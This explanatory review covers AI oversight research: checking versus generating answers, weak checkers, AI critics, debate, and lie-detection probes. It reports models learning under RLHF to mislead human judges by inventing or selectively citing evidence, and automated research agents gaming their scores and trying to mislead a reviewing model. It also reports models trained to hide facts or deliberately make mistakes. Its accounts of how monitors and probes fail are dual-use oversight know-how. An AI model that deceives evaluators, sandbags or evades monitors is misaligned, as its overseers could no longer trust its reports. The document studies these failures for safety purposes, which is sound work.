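Models that were better at solving problems were also better at checking answers, on average. On problems of medium difficulty, checking improved steadily with the checker's problem-solving ability. On hard maths problems, though, it levelled off at about 65%, where guessing gives 50%, and on hard problems in the other two domains stronger checkers were hardly any better.

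Together, these effects make a checker most useful for fairly weak producers. On maths problems that the models solved 70–80% of the time, using GPT-4o as a checker cut Gemma2-27B's lead over the smaller Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. With strong producers, GPT-4o did little better than a 7-billion-parameter checker, because neither caught many errors. This is a problem for scalable oversight, where the producer is supposed to be stronger than the checker. The models are from 2024 and 2025. Newer checkers will catch more of these errors, but they will also face subtler ones from newer producers.

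### Recalling a fact and recognising it

A model that doesn't know when a treaty was signed has no obvious way to check a proposed date, so checking a fact seems unlikely to be much easier than recalling it. Song and colleagues tested models on 3,610 trivia questions and found gaps between answering and checking of less than one point, even for a model that answered 41% of the questions correctly.

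Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, did find a gap between recognising facts and recalling them, by controlling what the models had learned. They invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and trained eight open models on ten sentences about each. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed and recognition declined more slowly. After training on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer to open questions but labelled both the new and old answers "true".

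Commercial models showed a similar pattern with real facts. GPT 5.4 gave the right score for NBA games from around 2013 half the time. When shown a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, an average accuracy of 84%. Guessing would average 50% on this checking task, so the model got 68% of the way from guessing to perfection, compared with about 50% for recall. It was therefore better at checking than at recall, but by less than the raw figures suggest. Checking also only helps someone who already has a candidate answer.

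Davidson and colleagues think the trivia test found no gap because the models had seen those facts often enough to recall whatever they could recognise. In their own tests, models also showed little gap on recent share prices, which are very well documented, and could neither recall nor recognise the most obscure lottery numbers. But frequent exposure can't explain the result for every trivia question, because even the largest model in the trivia test got most of them wrong.

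The choice of wrong answers may also matter. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers, so the wrong ones were those it had already found plausible. Davidson and colleagues mostly used wrong answers that someone else had made up. The choice made a difference in their test on the American music charts, where models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same chart position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

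### Why more attempts don't make up for a poor checker

A model that usually fails can keep trying until an answer passes the check. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, as is nearly true of a proof assistant, this works as long as the model sometimes succeeds and somebody pays for enough attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) explain in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* why it fails when the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers. The chance that an attempt is right and accepted stays the same from one attempt to the next, and so does the chance that it is wrong and accepted. More attempts therefore raise the chance that some answer is accepted, but not the chance that an accepted answer is right.

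Suppose a model gets a certain problem right on 20% of its attempts, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Each attempt then has an 18% chance of being right and accepted and an 8% chance of being wrong and accepted, so 69% of accepted answers are right. After N attempts, the chance that the checker has accepted nothing is 0.74ᴺ. If the model submits the first answer that passes, the results are:

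| Attempts allowed | At least one right answer exists if all are made | Nothing accepted | Right answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| 5 | 67% | 22% | 54% | 24% |
| 10 | 89% | 5% | 66% | 29% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 69% | 31% |

After a hundred attempts the model has almost certainly found a right answer, but it still submits a wrong one 31% of the time.

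Across many problems, more attempts can lower the share of accepted answers that are right. On a harder problem, where only 1% of attempts are right, only 8% of the answers the same checker accepted would be right. After ten attempts, 32% of the harder problems still have no accepted answer, compared with 5% of the easier ones. Further attempts therefore go mostly to the harder problems, where most accepted answers are wrong.

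Stroebl and colleagues measured this on short programming tasks. They used the original tests from the HumanEval benchmark as the checker and a much larger set of tests to establish which programs were right. Several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made, because too many of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong. They also counted a right program as a gain of 1 and a wrong one as a loss. When the loss was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if the attempts cost nothing.

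*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed those programs and found that the tests passed only 1.5% of wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B but 31% of those from GPT-4o. This finding and the earlier one can both be true because strong models write fewer wrong programs, so the stronger model's accepted work is more reliable overall even though its individual mistakes are harder to catch. For example, if GPT-4o got 90 of 100 programs right, about 3 of its 10 wrong ones would pass, or 3% of everything that passed. If Vicuna got 20 right, about 1 of its 80 wrong ones would pass, or nearly 6% of everything that passed.

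### Combining weak checkers

Several checkers with different weaknesses might catch errors that a single checker misses. Song and colleagues found that requiring answers to pass three kinds of check, rather than only the best one, raised the largest Qwen-2 model's gap on maths from about 2.5 points to 3.65.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 open models as checkers in a system called Weaver. Simply averaging their scores works poorly because some checkers are much worse than others. Weaver instead gives more weight to the reliable checkers, estimating reliability mainly from how often the checkers agree with one another.

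For example, suppose half the answers are right, and three checkers make errors independently, each equally likely to err on right and wrong answers. The first and second agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. If all three do better than chance, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 60%, respectively. This can be calculated without an answer key, although Weaver uses a few labelled questions to estimate the share of right answers.

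The producer, Llama 3.3 70B, gave 100 answers to each question. The table shows how often each method picked a correct answer on competition maths, on graduate-level science questions, and on average across those two sets and two general knowledge sets.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
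| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect checker | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

On average, Weaver closed about four fifths of the gap between taking the first answer and having a perfect checker. It slightly outperformed a single attempt by o3-mini, a much more capable reasoning model of the time.

The published figures imply that running all the checkers on 100 answers took about 34 times as much computation as producing the answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a small model to imitate Weaver's scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's performance and added less than 1% to the computation used to produce the answers. They trained and tested the small model on questions from the same sets, though, so this doesn't show how it would do on a new kind of task.

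Weaver's own scores don't always transfer well either. Iyengar applied the released scores to an older Llama model's answers to 646 GPQA questions. The top-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, which was worse than selecting an answer with one call to a randomly chosen judge model.

Shared blind spots are a particular problem for this method because two checkers with the same blind spot agree more often, which makes both look more reliable than they are. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 were each accepted by at least six of eight judge models. Taking the majority verdict of nine calls to these judges, instead of one verdict, raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51% to 53%.

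### More answers or more checking

Comparing methods at the same number of answers makes checking look better than it is, because it ignores the computation used for the checks. Singhi and colleagues compared methods at equal computation instead. In one set-up, a model wrote out its reasoning for every check, and each check was twice as long as an answer. Generating eight answers and checking each one 32 times therefore took as much computation as generating 8 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 520 answers without checks.

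The alternative was to use all the computation to generate answers and take the most common one. This voting is itself a crude check, and it works well for problems whose answer is a single number. Checking by a model needed several times as much computation to match it.

| Model and test | Computation to match voting's best result | Computation to beat it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
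| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, and AIME is a difficult mathematics competition. The gains are small and somewhat uncertain, since the MATH experiments used only 128 problems and a gain of 1.7% is about two problems. Checking helped more on difficult problems. Llama-3.1-8B's score on an earlier AIME nearly doubled, but this took 256 times the computation.

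Voting stops improving after enough attempts, so checking eventually does better. In Iyengar's example from MATH, voting accuracy stays near 43%, even though 98% of the problems have at least one right answer among the attempts. Voting also can't pick out a right answer that the model seldom gives, and it is hard to apply to essays or long programs, where no two answers are the same.

Singhi and colleagues found that, once the compute budget was large enough to make checking worthwhile, the best number of answers grew roughly as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per answer as the budget to the power 0.39. With ten times the budget, it would be best to generate about 3.7 times as many answers and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each.

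Iyengar's 2026 study suggests that no fixed rule of this kind works everywhere. It compared ways of dividing a budget between generating answers and calling judge models, with each call using as much of the budget as an answer. The table shows how many percentage points each rule fell below the best division chosen in hindsight.

| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One judge call per answer | 0.10 | 2.58 |
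| Nine judge calls per answer | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| Singhi and colleagues' rule, adapted | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Division planned from a labelled trial | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Extra calls didn't help on MATH-500, where the judges made too many of the same mistakes, but a moderate number was worthwhile on GPQA. The study used answers and verdicts that other researchers had published, so it doesn't cover the newest models.

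Checking can also lower the success rate when there is only one answer to check. A coding agent fixed 32.5% of the software problems in one benchmark with a single attempt at each. When a model vetted the fixes and rejected those it scored below 0.5, the success rate fell to 25.1%, because the model rejected some good fixes and the agent had no alternatives. This measure counts a rejected fix and a wrong one equally as failures, so a company that would suffer badly from a wrong fix might still prefer to have the fixes vetted.

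### Tasks with an answer key

To score a checker, researchers need to know which answers are right, so nearly all these experiments use problems with one short answer, programs with extensive tests or facts people can look up. These tasks already have a dependable check, so they are probably easier to check than most of the work people want AI to do. Zhou and colleagues expect their findings to hold wherever people can reliably define and check correctness, which leaves out much of alignment research and most strategic advice.

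Even on these tasks, a solution usually counts as right if its final answer matches the key. If a checker rejects a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning, the rejection is counted as a false alarm. The miss rates also cover only unintentional mistakes, not deliberate attempts to get past the checker.

The methods for improving checks also depend on answer keys. Iyengar's planner needs a trial on similar tasks with known answers, and Weaver needs a few labelled questions. If nobody can score a task, a developer can still count how often the checkers give the same verdict, but can't tell whether that verdict is right or a shared mistake.

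## Experiments in which people judge AI work

Much of the work people want from AI has no answer key, so developers ask people to judge it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The first model is then trained to give answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters keep missing the same kind of error, this training can lead the model to make it regularly.

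### Critics that point out flaws

A person who would overlook an error can often recognise it once somebody points it out. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants a function that only opens files inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir", and an AI critic points out that a directory with a similar name would also pass. A reader who might never have noticed this problem alone can confirm it with a single path, such as "/safedir-old/passwords.txt".

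Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether a model's criticisms help people find faults in summaries. Their model summarised one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and wrote criticisms of summaries. Reviewers listed every fault they could find, either alone or with eight of the model's criticisms. Those with the criticisms listed about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer.

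The extra criticisms could have been wrong, and the reviewers could have accepted them too easily. To check this, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, subtle flaw, then judge the reviewers' criticisms of those summaries.

| Result | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

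The share of false alarms hardly changed, but their number grew along with everything else, from about 0.23 per summary to 0.39.

Reviewers who had the critic's help still missed 55% of the planted flaws. Suppose half of a batch of summaries contain such a flaw, and reviewers never report one that isn't there. If a reviewer working alone reports nothing, the chance that the summary has a flaw falls from 50% to 42%. With the critic's help, it falls to 35%. The critic made reviewers much better at finding flaws, but a report of no flaws is still only weak evidence that a summary has none.

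A critic can also notice a flaw without mentioning it. Saunders and colleagues measured the gap between how well models could tell that an answer was flawed and how well they could say what was wrong. They found no clear sign that the gap was smaller in larger models. Leike, who worked on the study, wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that the gap was surprisingly small, but he was worried that it didn't shrink. He also suggested that the critic may have helped so much partly because the reviewers weren't very careful.

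OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to critique code. Contractors hid subtle bugs in ChatGPT's programs so that the researchers knew which errors to look for. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the software libraries. These reviewers were the people OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and better programmers might have found more bugs than CriticGPT.

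CriticGPT also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include both the real bug and a false one. Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the ones they disagreed with, which is easier than finding bugs unaided. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer along with the criticism, and in 24% of cases decided that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters who saw no criticism lowered the rating that much for only 6% of the answers called flawless. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in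 which it had reported a problem. About three quarters of the critic's complaints didn't lead to a substantially lower rating.

All the programs in this study were short. McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs spread across many lines, which may be hard to explain even after somebody has found them.

### Debates in front of a judge who knows less

The debate theorems assume that both debaters play as well as possible, so experiments have to test whether real models help real judges. Researchers often hide information from the judge so that the judge knows less than the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. Two models that could read the story argued for different answers. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and the arguments, including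 quotations that a program had checked against the story.

| Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 76% |

Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. This was encouraging, because more persuasive debaters could instead have been better at defending wrong answers.

But the judges without a debate saw none of the story, while those who had a debate saw the passages the debaters chose to quote. Some of the 28-point gain must come from reading those passages, and the figures don't show how much comes from the arguing.

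Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker models in place of human judges. On every kind of task, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser randomly assigned to argue for a right or wrong answer. Compared with judges answering alone, debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. The results were mixed when everyone had the same information and the debaters were only more capable. The second situation seems closer to supervising a model that reasons better than its supervisor, so the large gains on stories the judge couldn't see may not carry over to it.

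Judges' existing beliefs can also affect how much debate helps them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views to judge factual claims about Covid-19. Debate between two AI advisers improved accuracy by 10% overall compared with a single adviser, but the improvement was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs and only 4.7% for sceptics who had started out wrong. The judges who most needed correcting therefore improved least, which is the kind of systematic bias that Irving had warned about.

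Judges may also do worse as the debaters pull further ahead of them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, estimates how fast this happens, using models in both roles. The models played four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. Engels and colleagues rated the models' general ability with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player 400 points ahead would expect to score about 91% against the weaker one. For an overseer 400 points behind, they estimated these chances of success:

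| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for a hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

These estimates already assume the overseer can work through a chain of intermediate models, each supervising a slightly stronger one. The overseer did much better in debate than in the other games, but still failed nearly half the time. The figures come from curves fitted to matches between models, so they don't measure how a person would do.

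### What training on approval does to the judges

Training a producer on a judge's approval can also raise the judge's miss rate. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right. The researchers checked these verdicts against the correct ones, both for answers from before training and for answers from after it.

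Training made the models better at convincing people but not at doing the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and 18.3 points on the programming task.

Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone. They learned to invent evidence or cite it selectively, and to defend wrong answers more consistently. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests people were likely to run. People with more than ten minutes might have caught more of these errors. Still, a miss rate measured before training could be a poor guide to the rate afterwards, because training selects for answers that this kind of judge approves.

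AI critics could help the judges notice such errors, but McAleese and colleagues point out that critics may introduce biases of their own. If the critics consistently make the same mistakes, the model being trained can learn to exploit those too.

Another remedy is to train the producer to write answers that are easy to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried this on school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first found that training a strong model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to follow, and that people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them.

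They then set up a game with three roles:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" producer earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" producer earns rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

The verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the ones that fooled it, and the game repeats. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful producer became more accurate. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful producer's solutions, although the only checker used in training was a small model.

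However, they became worse at judging the sneaky producer's solutions. The same training that makes honest solutions clearer also produces a model whose wrong solutions are more convincing, so the benefit depends on deploying the right model. Training for clarity also reduced accuracy, since the model trained only for correct answers solved more problems. The game needs an answer key to decide which producer to reward, so it doesn't show how to get checkable answers on tasks where nobody knows what is correct.

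### Whether agreement means that reviewers are right

When researchers have no answer key, they often measure whether judges agree. Leike relied on this in 2022 when he argued that people could evaluate alignment research produced by AI. He estimated that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes at least a few months of full-time work, or over 1,000 hours. Four three-hour reviews take 12 hours. When the conference sent the same papers to two committees, the two committees agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time, which Leike called incredibly high for so little effort.

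The 77% agreement is less impressive once we allow for chance. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, which is about the usual rate at NeurIPS. Two committees that decided at random would both accept 6.25% of the papers and both reject 56.25%, so they would agree on 62.5%. The real committees got only about 39% of the way from 62.5% to perfect agreement. At a 25% acceptance rate, 77% agreement also means that each committee would reject about 46% of the papers the other accepted.

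Leike is still right that the reviews contain signal, and he reports 94% agreement on accepting the papers rated highly enough for a talk or a spotlight. But two committees can agree and both be wrong, because both might like a clearly written paper that uses a popular method, and neither is likely to rerun the paper's experiments in 12 hours. Leike limits his claim to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS and leaves open whether such papers advance knowledge.

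He also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, research by people would face the same problem. Someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, so every developer would have to find a solution alone. This is a good reply to anyone who doubts only the AI's work, but it gives us a reason to hope evaluation is easier without showing that it is.

### Expert taste in safety research

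In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers with between six months' and four years' experience scored 135 research proposals written by a Claude model. One proposal, for example, was to measure whether an AI system that notices signs of being monitored, such as delays, can use them to evade the monitor. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone, then revised their scores after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Each researcher spent about ten minutes per proposal in total.

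The researchers barely agreed at first. When a researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only for preferences about which a researcher reported strong confidence after a discussion.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues therefore kept 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was highly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with these verdicts 77% of the time. That is the agreement rate when at least one expert finds the choice clear, and it would be lower for proposals in general.

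The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' verdicts on 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even this result is barely distinguishable from chance. It is less certain still because the same proposal can appear in up to ten pairs.

Some of the gap arose because models focused on how well each proposal answered the question it responded to, although the rubric told judges not to. Fable 5 got 69% right when the two proposals responded to different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question raised the models' scores on those pairs by 17 percentage points.

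The comparison between people and models wasn't quite even, either. In a forum discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers had talked before reaching their verdicts, while the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked first. He argued that a reasoning model can use its thinking time to do something similar, and Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it had longer to think.

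Baig and colleagues also tested several models released after Fable 5, including Claude Opus 5, and none scored clearly better than chance. Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, and two other newer models scored near chance. AI models can now do research-level mathematics, so either that ability doesn't carry over to judging proposals or the benchmark doesn't measure good judgement. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, because nobody carried out the 135 projects to see which were worthwhile.

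The researchers' agreement doesn't establish that their judgments are correct. If two researchers make mistakes equally often and independently, agreeing 77% of the time would mean that each is right about 87% of the time. But if they tend to make the same mistakes, they could agree just as often and both be wrong in most cases. Researchers with similar training and reading may well make some of the same mistakes.

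Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. About 17% came from one person misreading the proposal, which more time or a second reader could fix. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work on new cases, and only an experiment could settle those. In 21%, the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success. More checking wouldn't resolve those disagreements, because the researchers didn't share a definition of a good proposal.

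*TastyBench* tries to avoid relying on human preferences by asking models to predict how quickly papers will gain citations. Frontier models were quite bad at this, but the benchmark's creators suspect that citations are a flawed measure of research quality. An objective score makes checking easy only if it measures what people want.

### Safety research with a score

Existing benchmarks provide scores for some safety problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, another model reviewed the code, and the small model was then trained with that method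 for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the agents used the scores to decide what to try next.

The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour a method closes. It combines three to five benchmarks by a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. With only two benchmarks, a method that closed 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other would score 40%, the square root of 0.8 × 0.2, and a method that made no progress on one would score zero. The evaluation also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

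The agents' best scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). Human researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The 28 researchers had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees.

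Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and the human researchers 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest wasn't equal. The human researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each behaviour and kept the best. Picking the highest of that many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. The corresponding chart in the paper compares the average of the agents' best methods with the average human idea, so part of the difference arises because only the agents' methods were selected by score.

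Tests the agents never saw provide stronger evidence that the methods work. On a hidden benchmark, the highest-scoring method beat the original model for all ten behaviours. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost always improved behaviour in longer conversations where another AI system tried to provoke it. But when agents had only one benchmark to improve, the results didn't carry over.

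A monitor found that agents cheated to raise their scores in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), though the true rate may be higher because this counts only the cheating the monitor caught. In most of these attempts, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, they built training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewing model. Chen and colleagues excluded all these attempts from their reported results, and they warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

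A similar approach had already worked on a more open problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 1 meant doing as well as a model trained on correct labels. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*. The researchers could score every attempt because they had the correct labels, even though the problem is how to train without them.

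In these projects, people did the laborious checking in advance, when they chose and validated the benchmarks. A program could then judge each new method with a short training run and a test. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or rare, and that others may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Without a benchmark, an agent has nothing to optimise, and checking for failures that take days to appear is slow.

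Scoring each method also doesn't show whether a finished system is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong case for safety even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. The studies behind such a case share methods and assumptions, and the agents that produce them share training data. Suppose five studies each have a 20% chance of being wrongly reassuring. If their errors are independent, all five will be wrong about once in 3,000 cases. If they are wrong only when an assumption they share is wrong, all five will be wrong in one case out of five, and a reviewer who treats them as independent will be far too confident.

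Reading the agents' work more closely doesn't reliably reveal such errors. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases from the organisation Arcadia Impact in which each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon. Researchers who looked through the logs often formed wrong or biased impressions of what had happened.

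## Lie detectors for language models compared with deepfake detectors

Lie detection for language models resembles deepfake detection more closely than any other part of AI oversight does. An AI agent's writing doesn't always show whether the agent is being honest, so some researchers look inside the model instead. They train a detector on honest and dishonest replies, much as others train deepfake detectors on real and fake faces, and then test it on kinds of dishonesty that were not in the training data.

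### How researchers train a probe

A language model represents each token as a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations, and updates the list at each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations at one layer and estimates the chance that the model is being dishonest.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses the probe-training recipe from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). The recipe uses about 200 simple statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The model processes each statement twice as if it had written it, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. Because the statement is the same both times, any difference in the model's activations must come from the instruction.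 The researchers leave out the activations for the last five tokens, so the probe doesn't get the end of the statement and can't simply learn whether it is true.

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get z, and converts z to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). In a toy model with activations of 1.5, 0.5 and 3, weights of 2, −1 and 0 and a constant of −1 give z = 3 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 1.5, so the probability of dishonesty is 0.82. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels. To judge a whole reply, researchers usually average the scores of its tokens and compare the result with a cut-off, often one that about 1% of ordinary chat replies exceed.

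Running a probe takes almost no compute. On Gemma 2 9B, the main model in Natarajan and colleagues' experiments, it takes about 3,600 multiplications per token, while the model needs about 9 billion to produce the token. Whether this counts as a low-compute check depends on the probe's error rate.

Deepfake detectors usually struggle with new generators. A lie-detection probe normally runs on the model it was trained on, but the kind of dishonesty can change. The model may have a different motive or role, or the lie may come from its training rather than an instruction. The standard method uses a model instructed to deceive, while supervisors mostly want to catch models that deceive without being told to.

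### From familiar lies to unfamiliar ones

Early probes failed on very small changes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that classifies statements as true or false. It classified about 82% of scientific facts correctly after training only on other topics. When they added a "not" to such facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. A probe that always ignored the "not" would get about 18% right, so the probe presumably ignored it much of the time. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–60%.

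Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to detect the intention to deceive instead of false statements. On Llama 3.3 70B, their probe had an AUC above 0.96 on tests such as one where the model, playing a trading bot, hides from its boss that it used an inside tip. They also reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the released code set the cut-off using scores for single tokens instead of whole replies. Correcting this error doesn't change the AUC, but the corrected probe caught only 73.2% of the deceptive replies in a role-playing test.

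Broader tests gave worse results. *Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, covers six kinds of situation, including some where a model is prompted to lie and some where researchers trained it to lie. In many of the six, the detectors did little better than guessing.

Natarajan and colleagues used ten sets of deceptive replies to measure how much a probe's familiarity with the type of deception matters. Probes trained on part of a set and tested on the rest had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The standard probe, trained on simple facts, averaged 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt openly tells the model to lie, but 0.374 on a test in which the model is under pressure to deny facts it knows. Rewording the instructions used in training raised the average to 0.721 with the best single wording, and to 0.797 with the best wording for each set. The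 0.797 is closer to an upper limit than to what a supervisor could expect, because the wordings were chosen with the answers already known.

A new dataset can also resemble the training data more than it appears to. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes had a perfect AUC on familiar data. Four of the five still scored above 0.95 on an unfamiliar set called AI Liar, but the best score on a role-playing set was 0.706. In both AI Liar and the training data, the honest and deceptive replies are identical and only the instructions before them differ, whereas in the role-playing set the replies themselves differ.

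### Lies that come from training

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied lies that models tell without being prompted to lie. They trained 13 models to hide something. Some treat the user as a woman, for example by choosing feminine word endings in a French translation, but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. Others deliberately make mistakes on maths questions in English and deny doing so.

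They compared three detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie. The first is the standard probe. The second, the did-you-lie probe, uses the model's activations while it answers whether it has just lied. For the third, the model is asked 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a reply, and the detector measures how strongly it leans towards "yes" on each. The table gives the AUC and the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies accepted. Guessing gives 0.5 on both.

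| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The standard probe still scored a trained-in lie higher than an honest reply 75% of the time, but very few lies reached its cut-off. Its balanced accuracy was 0.52, which means it caught 5% of the lies if its false alarm rate stayed at 1%. A better cut-off would catch more, but choosing one requires labelled examples of the new lies, as it does with deepfakes.

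When Cooney and colleagues only instructed an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, the standard probe and the unrelated questions did no better than guessing in balanced accuracy, so unfamiliar training was not the only cause of their failure. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85 on the same instructed behaviour, so its later drop probably comes from the training.

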